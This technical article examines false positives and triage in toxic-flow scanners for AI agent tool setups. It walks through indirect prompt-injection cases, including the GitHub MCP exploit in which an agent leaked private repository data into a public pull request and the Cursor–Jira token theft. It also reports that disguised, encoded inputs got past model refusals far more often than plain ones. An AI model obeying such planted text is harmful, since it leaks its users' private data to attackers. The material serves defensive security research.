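# False positives, alert fatigue and triage in toxic-flow scanners for AI agent setups

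## What a toxic-flow scanner reports and what counts as a false positive

A toxic-flow scanner is a security program for people who run AI agents. It reads the list of tools an agent can use and warns when an outsider could get the agent to combine some of them to leak private data or do damage. Each warning is called a finding, meaning that the scanner has reported it and nobody has yet checked it. Findings are common because many ordinary working setups contain such combinations. Triage is the job of deciding which findings to fix, test, accept or dismiss, and in what order. Loosely, a false positive is a warning that led to nothing, and alert fatigue is the decline in attention after many such warnings. This loose definition causes trouble because people who complain about false positives in toxic-flow reports mean at least four different things.

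### Agents, tools and injected instructions

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model writes text and also takes actions, such as opening a file, querying a database or sending a message. Each kind of action is a tool. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. According to *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), every tool has a schema, which gives its name, parameters and a plain-language description, and a handler, the code that does the work. The host program, such as Claude Desktop or Codex, fetches the schemas, and the model uses them to choose which tool to call and with what values. Some servers run on the user's machine and others run elsewhere on the network. An agent setup is the agent program together with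 its servers, tools, credentials and skills (folders of written instructions for particular kinds of task).

The model chooses the order of tool calls as it works. Each tool's output is added to the model's context, the text it works from, so the next call can use it. This makes agents useful, but it also allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

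An injected instruction does little harm if the agent can reach nothing valuable. Toxic-flow scanners look for setups that combine private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. The software developer Simon Willison identifies this combination as dangerous in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

### How a scan proceeds

The scanner that introduced the term "toxic flow" began as MCP-scan, from the Zurich company Invariant Labs. The security company Snyk announced in June 2025 that it had bought Invariant, and the scanner is now called Snyk Agent Scan.

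According to Snyk's README, the scanner first searches the places where known agents (Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code, Gemini CLI and others) keep their configuration files, which name the MCP servers. It then collects each server's tool descriptions. To get them from a server on the user's own machine, it has to start the server by running whatever command the configuration file contains, so it first shows the user the command and asks for consent. If the user declines, the server doesn't start. The scanner runs some checks locally and sends the tool names and descriptions to Snyk for the remaining checks.

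Next, the scanner assigns roles to each tool. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) describes AI classifiers that label tools as destructive, sensitive or public, and a labelled dataset that the scanner consults. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a study of attacks on MCP, sorts tools into much the same roles, which it calls external ingestion, privacy access and network disclosure. It also uses a language model to label the tools, giving the model all of a server's tools at once. In both cases the label is a judgement about what a tool can do, and Agent Scan bases that judgement mainly on a name and a few sentences of description.

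Once the roles are in place, the scanner looks for dangerous combinations. Invariant Labs (2025) published this method, called toxic flow analysis, on 29 July 2025. An agent may use any subset of its tools, and 20 tools have 2^20 subsets, a little over a million, which is too many to check by hand. The analysis instead builds a graph of possible tool sequences and marks each tool with properties such as how far to trust its output, how sensitive its data is and whether it could carry data out. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes the second step, which is to find the sequences that would break security if they ran and score them. The analysis is also designed to use data recorded from agents in production, though a scan of a developer's laptop works from the configuration. The technique is still new, and Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an entry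 in the consultancy's survey of technologies, kept its tentative rating of "Assess" in the April 2026 update, although Thoughtworks strongly encouraged teams to run the analysis.

Finally the scanner reports. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two toxic flows:

- TF001, the data leak flow, needs three components. An untrusted-content tool returns text an outsider could have written, such as a web page. A private-data tool brings confidential data into the agent's context, for example by reading a local file. A public sink lets data reach the outsider, perhaps through a public repository or a WhatsApp message.
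- TF002, the destructive flow, needs two: an untrusted-content tool, and a tool that can do something irreversible, such as deleting files or sending money. It needs no private data and no channel out.

In both, the attack begins when the agent uses the untrusted-content tool for an unrelated task. One tool can fill several roles, and one server's tools can fill all of them. Willison gives the example of the server for Supabase, a database service, which provides the whole trifecta by itself.

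Snyk reports from late 2026 may not include the codes TF001 and TF002. By May 2026, a review on the site Gearscope listed toxic flows under the codes W015 to W020. A copy of the README on TypingMind marks the 0.5 versions of Agent Scan, which print issue codes, for deprecation and shows a new output from version 0.6. In autumn 2026, Snyk announced in its *Product Updates* that the experimental `snyk agent-scan` command now reports "risk indicators instead of issue codes" and told users to update scripts that read the old output.

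The company's product for whole organisations departs further from the original scheme. According to Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, it scores every server from 0 to 1,000 on each of several indexes, among them untrusted content, private data and destructive capabilities, and by default raises an issue only at 600 or above. There is no index for public sinks or for combinations. The product also matches local servers against a catalog instead of starting them. Its report shows an owner some of the parts of a toxic flow on each server, but the owner has to work out whether they combine into one. The older definitions are still the clearest account of what to look for.

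### The GitHub exploit of May 2025

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes a flow that was certainly real, which the company found with its own analyzer. The researchers set up a demonstration GitHub account with a public repository containing a Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal material. They then connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's official MCP server.

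1. The attacker opens an issue, a kind of public bug report, in the Pacman repository. Anyone on GitHub may do this. The issue asks for information about the author and contains instructions for an agent.
2. The account's owner asks the agent to look at the open issues in that repository, a harmless request.
3. The agent, running the model Claude 4 Opus, goes through the list and reads the attacker's issue.
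4. It follows the instructions and reads the private repositories, which the owner's credentials allow.
5. It opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository, and writes what it found into it. The text included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

One server fills all three TF001 roles here. Reading issues brings in untrusted content, reading private repositories brings in private data, and the pull request is the public sink. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve individual tool calls by default, which gives them a chance to stop the attack. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow" and so give up that chance.

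The victim was a demonstration account, so nothing was stolen, but the whole predicted effect did occur, which a warning alone doesn't show. Zha and colleagues distinguish three levels of result for SCAN-MCP, their scanner of MCP server code. A candidate is a path that passes automatic checks on structure and data types. A reported finding adds a sketch of an attack and names the effect that someone should observe if it works. A finding is confirmed when a human analyst reproduces that effect in an isolated sandbox. (On their sample, analysts confirmed 19 of 20 tool-chain reports, a figure discussed in the next section.) A TF001 warning on its own has been through none of these steps, so it is a candidate at best.

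### A prediction about a setup

The GitHub MCP server used in the demonstrated attack had no bug, as both heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* and Invariant Labs report. Invariant Labs adds that GitHub could not fix the problem with server patches alone. The main thing to understand about a toxic-flow finding is that it can be valid even when the server has no bug, which is easy to forget when the finding is listed beside ordinary vulnerabilities.

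*VIPER-MCP* (2026) presents an ordinary scanner, which looks for defects in the source code of MCP servers. It treats the values a caller passes to a tool as tainted and computes every route by which one could reach a dangerous operation, such as a shell command, without passing through code that makes it safe. Each alert records where the value enters, where it reaches the dangerous operation, every step between and the standard category of the weakness. A developer can check the alert by reading those lines of code and, if it is right, fix the defect by changing them.

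A TF001 finding is a conditional prediction that data can leave if an outsider's text reaches the agent, the model obeys it, and nothing halts the calls that follow. The finding doesn't point to a line of code, because every tool in it may work exactly as its maker intended. For the same reason, Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* observes, scanning the code of each tool will not reveal the problem. A scanner that reads only tool names and descriptions has no evidence about whether any of the conditions holds in a particular setup. It therefore makes more sense to ask which part of the prediction fails than to ask whether the finding is "true", as one would with a code defect.

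### Four things people call a false positive

**A tool has the wrong role.** Suppose an agent has a tool called `send_report`, described as "Sends the weekly report", that only saves a PDF in a folder on the same machine. A classifier could easily label it a public sink. The resulting TF001 finding is wrong about the tool, and correcting the label removes it. But if the agent also has a terminal that can make web requests, private data can leave through the terminal, and an owner who dismisses the warning because `send_report` is harmless also dismisses a real flow. The finding is then a false positive if it is scored on the tool's label, but not if it is scored on whether the agent can leak data.

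**The roles are right, but data cannot pass between the tools.** Attackers usually steal data through a web-fetching tool by getting the model to build an address containing the secret and visit it on their server. Willison describes how Anthropic's web fetch tool for Claude prevents this by fetching only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, not ones the model has composed. The labels are defensible because the tool does take in outsiders' text and send requests to outsiders' servers, but the model cannot write the secret into a request. The line between this case and a wrong label is not sharp when a role means "able to send data out". Anthropic warns that some risk remains, and an attacker's page with one link for each letter of the alphabet might in principle leak a secret slowly through the agent's choice of links.

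Impossible paths are probably rarer in toxic flows than in ordinary code, because the model can copy anything in its context into any parameter that accepts free text. They occur mostly when the last tool accepts only narrow input, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. SCAN-MCP uses structural and type checks to discard impossible paths before anyone sees them, but it has the source code to work from.

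**The path exists, but something in this setup blocks it.** In December 2025, GitHub added a Lockdown mode to its MCP server (GitHub, 2025). With the mode on, the tool that reads an issue from a public repository returns an error if the issue's author lacks permission to push code there, and the tools that read comments filter out those written by such people. The stranger's issue in the Pacman repository would no longer reach the agent through that tool. But the server still offers the same kinds of tool under the same names, so a scanner that relies on names and descriptions would report the same result. The finding would be correct about the tools and the route, but wrong about this setup while Lockdown mode is on.

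Whether a finding counts as a false positive can depend on when it is judged. Lockdown mode is off by default and does not restrict content from trusted collaborators. In July 2026, OSV's vulnerability database entry *GO-2026-5779* (2026) recorded a flaw in the mode itself. The web version of the server shared one Lockdown object among its users and could mix up their connections to GitHub. Anyone who had dismissed a finding because of Lockdown mode then had reason to recheck it.

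Human approval is another way to block a toxic flow, but vendors disagree about whether the definition of the danger should account for it. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists autonomous action without approval as the third element of the trifecta, whereas Willison lists communication with the outside. An agent whose owner checks every call therefore falls outside GitLab's trifecta but still matches TF001.

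**The path is exploitable and the owner accepts the risk.** Willison quotes a researcher who reported to Google that its coding program Antigravity could leak data through images after reading instructions hidden in code comments or documentation. The researcher wrote that Google "flagged my report as intended behavior". Google's page for bug reports later listed data theft by prompt injection as a known issue it was working to fix, and this made further reports ineligible for a reward. A scanner that warned of this flow would be right about the roles, the route and the setup, but a team that counts a warning as useful only when it leads to a change would still record it as noise.

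Google accepted the risk as the maker of a product. The owner of a single setup does the same by reading the warning and keeping the tools, which can be sensible. But recording the warning as a false positive is a mistake, because the record then shows no exposure where there is one. Decisions to accept a risk can also be reversed. Zha and colleagues reported a confirmed flaw in a widely used browser-automation server and were told it was out of scope, but the same unsafe behavior was later patched.

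### Precision, recall and base rate

Three ratios describe how well a scanner does, and each depends on what counts as a real problem. Precision is the share of findings that are real. Recall is the share of real problems that the scanner reports. The base rate is the share of all setups, scanned or not, that have the problem. The counts below are invented for illustration and cover 200 agent setups with at most one finding each. "Exploitable" means that an attack would work in that setup as it stands.

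| | Exploitable | Not exploitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner reports a flow | 18 | 54 | 72 |
| Scanner reports nothing | 2 | 126 | 128 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is 18 out of 72, or 25%. Recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The base rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%.

The 54 findings that lead nowhere might consist of 9 that rest on a wrong role, 15 in which the data cannot pass, and 30 in which a setting blocks the path. The owners of 6 of the 18 exploitable setups might also decide to accept the risk. A vendor who checks only whether the scanner labelled the tools correctly counts 63 of the 72 findings as correct and can advertise a precision of 88%. Also requiring that data can pass lowers the figure to 67%. A tester who tries each attack in the setup as it stands gets 25%, and a manager who counts only the findings that owners act on gets 17%. All four figures are arithmetically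 correct and describe the same report, so a precision figure for a toxic-flow scanner means very little unless the reader knows which findings were counted as correct.

Precision also depends on the base rate. The scanner in the table flags 90% of exploitable setups and 30% of the others. If *r* is the first share, *f* the second and *b* the base rate, precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If half of all setups were exploitable, the same scanner's precision would rise to 75%. At a base rate of 1%, it would fall to about 3%. A figure measured on servers that researchers picked because they looked risky will therefore overstate the scanner's precision on an ordinary company's laptops.

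Recall is harder to measure, because the bottom row of the table stays unknown unless someone tests setups the scanner didn't flag. Misses are usually discovered through someone else's attack. On 1 August 2025, Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity Labs published one against Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. An outsider emails a company's support address, and the email becomes a ticket in Jira, the company's issue tracker. A developer then has Cursor work on the ticket. The ticket contains instructions to find "apples", defined as long strings beginning with the characters that many access tokens start with, and the agent sends the token it finds to the attacker in a web request. Snyk Labs identified all three TF001 roles in the attack (reading Jira, reading local files and making web requests) but acknowledged that MCP-scan would have missed the flow. The scanner checked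 only servers the user had installed, and the attack used tools built into Cursor. Snyk added the `--include-built-in` option to cover those tools.

Snyk's current product still leaves some servers without a risk assessment. It gives a server the status "Discovery only" when, for example, the server requires credentials the scanner doesn't have, the analysis times out, or a local server is missing from the catalog. When an owner counts setups with no findings, these servers should be counted separately from those Snyk scanned and found clean.

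## How often flagged flows turn out to be exploitable

Nobody has published the share of TF001 toxic-flow warnings on ordinary people's setups that an attacker could exploit. Researchers have measured several similar things, with results ranging from 95% of reports confirmed to warnings that carry no information. Most of the spread comes from differences in the evidence each scanner had and in what the checkers did before calling a report real.

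### Tool chains found in source code

The most careful measurement comes from SCAN-MCP, which Zha and colleagues ran on 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. They collected the servers from GitHub and four marketplaces between April and July 2025. Working from each server's source code, SCAN-MCP goes roughly like this:

1. It finds the handler for each tool and extracts that code, along with the local functions the handler calls. It drops any tool whose handler it can't identify, which happened for about 11% of them.
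2. A language model lists what each tool takes in and what it can do, choosing from a fixed set of types such as "file read" or "command execution".
3. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the output or side effect of tool A could feed tool B, or could create a condition that B needs. On the servers that the researchers later examined by hand, 79% of these judgements were rejections.
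4. Ordinary code joins the accepted pairs into chains. It keeps a chain only if the chain starts with untrusted input, ends in an operation that can affect the server or reach the network, passes data at least once and has no more than four tools.
5. The model sketches an attack, giving the calls to make, the inputs, and an effect that a tester could observe, such as a new file on the disk.

This produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools. The reports were unchecked, so these counts are weak evidence of how common real problems are. To find out how many reports were right, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, stratified by marketplace and programming language, which had 150 reports between them. Analysts then tried each sketched attack in a sandbox, calling the tools themselves. The predicted effect appeared for 19 of the 20 tool-chain reports and 105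 of the 130 single-tool reports, or 83% overall. Some of the other 26 stayed unconfirmed because the server needed a login or a storage service that the analysts didn't have, so not all 26 are mistakes.

Zha and colleagues tested whether the 19 chains were really single-tool flaws with unnecessary steps in front. They attacked the last tool in each chain on its own, from the same clean starting state and with the same privileges, using ordinary, repeated and encoded inputs. The effect appeared in none of the 19 cases. One of their examples shows why. A server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses any command containing `rm`, which deletes files. The attacker uses the first tool to write a script that contains `rm`, then asks the second to run the script. The command tool checks only the text of the command, which doesn't contain `rm`.

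Twenty reports is a small number, though. The Wilson score interval, a standard way to put a 95% range around a proportion *p* from *n* observations, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 20, this comes to (1.046 ± 0.135) / 1.192, or about 76% to 99%. That range is too narrow, because the formula assumes 20 independent observations and the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers. Chains on the same server share code, so they will often all be exploitable or all be false positives. If the sample is equivalent to about ten independent reports, nine of them confirmed, the range becomes 60% to 98%.

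The 20 tool-chain reports that the analysts checked also included none from servers with 50 or more tools, although those servers produced 31% of the tool-chain reports in the full collection.

### The same test for other scanners

Zha and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same 100 servers and put their reports through the same sandbox procedure. Semgrep is a general-purpose, rule-based code checker. A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard) is Tencent's scanner, which uses a language model. Cisco's mcp-scanner ran in a mode that compares each tool's code with its description. The "bare language model" is the model SCAN-MCP uses for its reasoning, given the raw code without SCAN-MCP's other components.

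| Scanner | Single-tool reports confirmed | Tool-chain reports confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| Bare language model | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 | 51% |
| A.I.G | 70 of 191 | no reports | 37% |
| Semgrep | 27 of 141 | no reports | 19% |
| Cisco mcp-scanner | 0 of 2 | no reports | 0% |

The people who ran this comparison also built the winning tool, so the results call for some caution. The three blanks in the tool-chain column belong to scanners that, as configured, looked at one tool at a time, so they aren't failures. The kinds of mistake are still informative. Semgrep flagged dangerous operations that no caller could reach. A.I.G treated ordinary error messages as leaks. The bare language model proposed chains in which no file or value passed from one tool to the next. That last mistake is the most worrying for a toxic-flow scanner, which also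 has to infer whether two tools connect.

SCAN-MCP was right about most of what it reported, but it missed a good deal. The bare language model found 44 real single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP did not report, so at least 149 existed and SCAN-MCP's recall on them was at most 70%. (With its filters switched off, SCAN-MCP also turned up eight more real chains, along with a great many false ones.)

Few studies check what a scanner misses. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, is an exception. Its raters labelled 294 findings from a code scanner, 42 for each class of problem, and checked 120 files in which the scanner had reported nothing. They found a real issue in two of the 120. Precision was lowest for insecurely stored secrets, at 38%. The raters read the code but did not attempt any exploits, so their judgement that an issue is real is weaker evidence of exploitability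 than a result from Zha and colleagues' sandbox. They also counted undecidable cases as false positives, which lowers the measured precision.

### What the 95% leaves out

The figure of 19 in 20 can't be applied to a TF001 warning, because a toxic-flow scanner on a laptop usually has no source code to analyze. SCAN-MCP also covers only chains within one server, so it would not report a flow that reads a web page through one server and posts to a chat channel through another. Zha and colleagues left Snyk's scanner out of their comparison because it examines deployed configurations instead of code.

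The largest gap is that the analysts made the tool calls themselves. They played the study's attacker, a remote user who can call the tools through ordinary prompts or the programming interface, so no agent had to be persuaded to make them. The chain that most resembles a toxic flow uses a server that controls a web browser. The agent opens the attacker's page, clicks the page's file-selection button, and uploads a sensitive file from the user's machine. In the sandbox, the file did reach the attacker's address, but an analyst chose those three calls. In a real attack, the text on the page would have to get the model to choose them while it was working on another task.

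The 95% therefore means that nearly every chain reported by a scanner with access to the code works for someone who sets out to use it.

### Tests with an agent in the loop

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, including OpenClaw, AutoGPT and LangChain, all running on GPT-5.1. Together they had 998 tools. The paper's program, also called ChainFuzzer, first found 199 tools in which an input can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It then worked backwards to other tools that could supply the dangerous input, which gave 2,388 candidate chains.

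The researchers sampled ten chains from each application and checked every link against the tools' interfaces and code. In 183 of the 200 chains (91.5%), every link was correct, meaning that data can pass from each tool to the next. This result doesn't show that anyone exploited the chains.

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 distinct vulnerabilities by exploiting them, in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. The share of candidate chains that an attacker could use might be well above the 13% obtained by dividing 302 by 2,388, because the paper counts flaws, and many chains can lead to a single flaw. The 2,388 chains end in only 199 tools, an average of 12 chains per tool.

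A flagged flow can be exploitable even if a test attack on it fails. Wu and colleagues took 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities and attacked each one five times with a straightforward malicious input. Only 91 of the 500 attempts worked (18%), largely because the model refused or watered down the input. They then tried five disguised versions of each input, for example encoded or split into fragments, and 443 of 500 worked (89%). The difference is probably a little exaggerated, because disguised inputs had helped to find many of these vulnerabilities. Still, a tester who tried the straightforward attack once would have dismissed most of them as false positives.

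However, ChainFuzzer doesn't show whether a stranger's text can hijack an agent. Before it attacks, it rewrites the user's request until the agent runs the whole target chain five times in a row. The agent completed the chain in 27% of runs with the first drafts of these requests and in 95% with the rewritten ones. In 140 of the 365 vulnerabilities, the malicious input came from outside content such as a web page, the route used by indirect prompt injection. In the other 225, it came from the user. Even in those 140 cases, the user had asked for the sequence of steps that did the damage. In the GitHub exploit of May 2025, by contrast, the owner asked the agent only to look at the open issues, and the remaining steps came from the attacker's text.

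*VIPER-MCP* sends its attacks through an agent too. After its code analysis raises an alert, a language model writes a prompt intended to trigger the flaw, an agent connected to the running server receives it, and the program revises the prompt based on the result. It reports a vulnerability only if the attack has a concrete, observable effect. It reported 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities from 39,884 server repositories, and 67 of them have identifiers in the public CVE catalogue. All 106 are confirmed, but the program had already discarded every alert it couldn't exploit, so this doesn't show what share of the alerts in an ordinary scan report are exploitable.

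The case studies show how much an agent can hinder an exploit. One server, context-sync, passed a file path into a shell command inside double quotes, so an attacker needed a path that closed the quotes and added a command. The agent kept correcting the strange-looking path before sending it, and it took eight rounds of rewriting before the path got through intact and the command ran. This resistance came from the model's tendency to produce well-formed inputs, not from a security setting, and a scanner that looks at code or descriptions can't account for it.

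VIPER-MCP also excludes tools designed to do dangerous things. If a tool's stated purpose is to run shell commands, running one is expected behavior and doesn't count as a vulnerability. This rule makes sense for finding bugs, but a toxic flow doesn't require a bug, so a setup could have none of the vulnerabilities VIPER-MCP looks for and still contain a toxic flow.

### Private data on paths that cross servers

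Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a cross-server measurement in *AgentRaft*, but their study involves no attacker. They examine what they call data over-exposure, in which an agent sends an outsider more data than the user asked for and more than the task needs. In their main example, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent reads the whole transaction record and also includes the card number and security code.

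AgentRaft is a program that maps which of an agent's tools can pass data to which, and finds every path from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data out. It writes five requests for each path, and three language models then vote on whether each extra item in the outgoing message was necessary. The four test agents each had tools from four servers. One agent combined GitHub, a file system, a database and a program for controlling the desktop. The tools were re-creations that followed published specifications and ran in a simulated environment. AgentRaft flagged 319 of 474 paths. Two researchers checked the requests, logs and outgoing messages and agreed with 295 of the flags, a precision of 92%.

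Those 295 are also 62% of all the tested paths from private data to an outsider. On each of them, at least one of five ordinary requests led the agent to send something it shouldn't have.

Lin and colleagues then ran the same paths through five real agent programs, all using the same model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Over-exposure occurred on 759 of the 2,337 paths that the agents completed, or 32%. This time the verdicts came from the voting models, and the researchers inspected only some of the records by hand. Claude Code over-shared in 12% of individual requests and Codex in 34%, although both used the same model and tools. The rate differed even more by kind of work, with over-sharing in 42% of requests in the social-media setups and 5% in the data-analysis setups.

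In every case the user had asked the agent to send something to an outsider, so these results don't give an exploit rate. They do show that private data often ended up in these agents' outgoing messages without anyone trying to steal it, which undercuts one of the usual reasons for dismissing a TF001 finding, that this would never happen. The results also suggest that two owners with the same tools, and so the same scan report, can face quite different risks because they run different agent programs.

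### Scanners that see only descriptions

All the high figures so far come from programs that could read code, run the tools, or both. Scanners that work mainly from what a server advertises do much worse. However, most of these tests measure whether a scanner can recognize a hostile or defective server rather than a toxic flow.

For *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote malicious servers covering 12 categories of attack, ran existing scanners on them, and concluded that the scanners were insufficient. The categories suggest a possible reason, since they include attacks placed in a server's startup code, a tool's internal logic, and the text a tool returns, none of which appears in a tool's description.

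*MCP Security Lab & Guardrail Tool*, by the GitHub user windshock, is the only published test that gives a precision figure for Snyk's scanner. The lab has 11 small servers, eight of them vulnerable, and a list of 24 findings a scanner should report. Snyk's scanner found 4 of them, missed 20 and raised 8 false alarms, for a precision of 33% and a recall of 17%. Cisco's scanner, in its offline mode, found 1 and raised 1 false alarm. Windshock's own tool, mcp-guard, found all 24 with no false alarms.

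There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The author wrote the servers, the answer key and the winning scanner. With only twelve findings, the Wilson interval for 4 out of 12 runs from 14% to 61%. The answer key lists problems such as missing authentication and unrestricted file access, whereas Snyk's scanner looks for manipulative tool descriptions, as windshock acknowledges. mcp-guard also did not repeat its perfect score on more realistic material. It blocked four of five honest configurations taken from the documentation of real products, while Snyk's scanner wrongly flagged one or two of the same five.

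Two larger tests cover Cisco's scanner. *VIPER-MCP* used it as a point of comparison on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had found free of such flaws. With a strong language model, GPT-5.4, judging the tool descriptions, Cisco's scanner flagged 35 of the vulnerable servers and 32 of the clean ones. It tended to flag tools that were powerful and legitimate, and it missed flaws that were visible only in the code. (VIPER-MCP itself caught 120 and raised no false alarms, but 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were in the set because VIPER-MCP had discovered them. If it found all of those again, it caught 53 of the other 63, or 84%.)

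A third scanner in that comparison, MCPSafetyScanner, probes running servers with a team of language-model agents. It flagged 47 of the vulnerable servers and 56 of the clean ones, so the servers it flagged were slightly less likely to be vulnerable than the ones it passed.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the other large test in an appendix to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They took 31 real third-party servers, made malicious changes to the source code by hand to imitate a compromised package, and recorded agents using both versions. They ran Cisco's scanner offline on the tool lists from 1,907 of these sessions, with its ten sets of text-matching rules and no language model. It flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others. It missed injected instructions in wording its rules didn't match, and it couldn't detect changes made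 only in the code.

### What such a flag does to the odds

The scanner's recall is 15.9%, but Bayes' rule shows that a flag from it carries no information. The odds that a server is bad after a flag equal the odds before the scan multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the scanner flags bad servers divided by the rate at which it flags good ones.

The scanner flags 15.9% of malicious servers and 16.3% of good ones, a ratio of about 0.98. Suppose that 100 servers in 1,000 are malicious. The scanner would flag 16 of those and 147 of the 900 good ones. Of the 163 flagged servers, 9.8% would be malicious, compared with 10% of all servers and 10.0% of the unflagged ones. Checking the flagged servers would therefore be no better than checking servers picked at random.

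The same sum for the other results, again starting from 10%:

| Scanner and test | Flags among bad servers | Flags among good servers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a real problem after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, offline rules (King and colleagues) | 15.9% | 16.3% | 0.98 | 9.8% |
| Cisco, with language model (*VIPER-MCP*) | 26.9% | 24.6% | 1.09 | 10.8% |
| MCPSafetyScanner (*VIPER-MCP*) | 36.2% | 43.1% | 0.84 | 8.5% |
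| Invented scanner with 90% recall | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 25% |

The small differences between the first three rows are probably noise. King and colleagues also tested a standard rule engine that watches what programs do on the machine as they run, and it flagged every session, malicious or harmless. Its recall was 100%, but its likelihood ratio was exactly 1, so an alert was no evidence of malice. A vendor's recall figure is therefore useless without the false-positive rate from the same test. Scanners of agent skills face the same trade-off. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), only scanners that missed nearly everything had low false-alarm rates. *After the Party* (2026) found that skill scanners often contradict one another.

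TF001 warnings are not necessarily as uninformative. King and colleagues chose attacks that leave few traces in a tool's description, and a description is the wrong place to look for a hidden change in code. But whether a tool reads web pages or sends email is usually clear from an honest description. Lin and colleagues offer some evidence with AgentRaft, which works out which tools can feed which from their parameter types, names and descriptions. Checked against a map the researchers made by hand, 94% of the links it reported were right, and it found 91% of the true ones. So a scanner that uses only descriptions may be fairly good at detecting that a route exists and still be very poor at detecting a malicious server. When a report mixes the two kinds of finding, each needs a separate level of trust.

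### The figure nobody has

As of December 2026, no one has published a precision figure, based on attempted exploits, for cross-server toxic flows in real users' setups. Zha and colleagues confirmed chains within single servers. Wu and colleagues tested applications with their own tools, using requests that asked for the chain. Lin and colleagues combined servers but did not include an attacker. Larger surveys of public servers mostly count warnings, and AppSec Santa describes its 33-server audit as a comparison of coverage, not accuracy.

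The gap is understandable, because filling it would mean recruiting people willing to have their working setups scanned, then attacking each flagged flow with planted text. The agent would need to be doing an unrelated task during each attack, with the owner's real settings and approvals in place. Every finding would need its own attack and, given ChainFuzzer's figures of 18% and 89%, several versions of it.

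The precision of a set of TF001 findings is the product of three shares: the share of findings that have a real route, the share of those in which the agent obeys the planted text, and the share of those in which nothing in the setup blocks the attack. The first share seems to be high, since the studies that checked links between tools by hand found more than 90% of them correct, even where the program worked largely from descriptions. Assuming that share is also 90% for toxic-flow scanners and that no setting blocks anything, precision would be 16% if agents obeyed as often as they did in ChainFuzzer's tests with obvious inputs, and 80% if they obeyed as often as they did with disguised ones. Neither figure is an estimate, because those tests used vulnerabilities already known to work and users who had asked for the chain. The gap between the figures comes entirely from how the attacker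 worded the input, which no scan of a tool list can measure.

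## Why ordinary developer setups trigger so many warnings

The number of toxic flows in a setup grows by multiplication. Suppose an agent has *u* untrusted-content tools, *p* private-data tools and *s* public sinks. If a scanner assumes the agent can use its tools in any order, it can combine every untrusted-content tool with every private-data tool and every sink, and list *u* × *p* × *s* flows that match TF001.

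### Counting the flows in a four-server setup

A developer might connect one agent to four servers: filesystem, which reads and writes local files; fetch, which retrieves web pages; GitHub; and Slack. The counts below are illustrative, since actual counts depend on each server's version and settings and on how the scanner assigns roles.

| Server | Untrusted-content tools | Private-data tools | Public sinks |
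|---|---|---|---|
| filesystem | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| fetch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GitHub | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Slack | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | 8 |

This gives 7 × 9 × 8 = 504 flows. Only 68 stay within one server (60 in GitHub and 8 in Slack). The other 436 cross servers, so a reviewer who checked one server at a time would miss them.

A fifth server with two tools in each role, such as an issue tracker, would raise the total to 9 × 11 × 10 = 990. Real servers can be much larger than the ones in the table. PolicyLayer, which sells controls on agents' tool calls, counted 83 tools on GitHub's server in its blog post *We Scanned Popular Open Source MCP Configs. Here's What We Found* and classed 45 of them as "write" tools. If a scanner treated all 45 as public sinks, the four-server example would have 48 sinks and 3,024 flows.

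A much smaller setup can still have at least one flow. The filesystem and fetch servers alone produce four, because fetch brings in outsiders' text and can also send data out in the URL it requests. Other sources and tools can fill the same roles. Snyk Labs points out that in the attack on Cursor through Jira, public pull requests could have replaced the tickets and a database could have replaced the local files. A developer whose agent reads bug reports and works on private code will usually have tools that fill all three roles.

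All 504 flows follow from the 24 role labels in the table, so they aren't separate problems. Each private-data label appears in 56 flows (7 × 8), each sink label in 63 and each untrusted-content label in 72. A report that listed every flow would repeat the same 24 labels across hundreds of entries, so scanners group the flows and name only some of the tools. According to a copy of its README on mcp.directory, Snyk's scanner shows only the top three tools by default, and the `--full-toxic-flows` option shows every tool that could take part.

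The short list is easier to read, but a developer can mistake it for the whole problem. If a report on the example setup named three sinks and the developer disabled only those, five sinks and 315 flows would remain.

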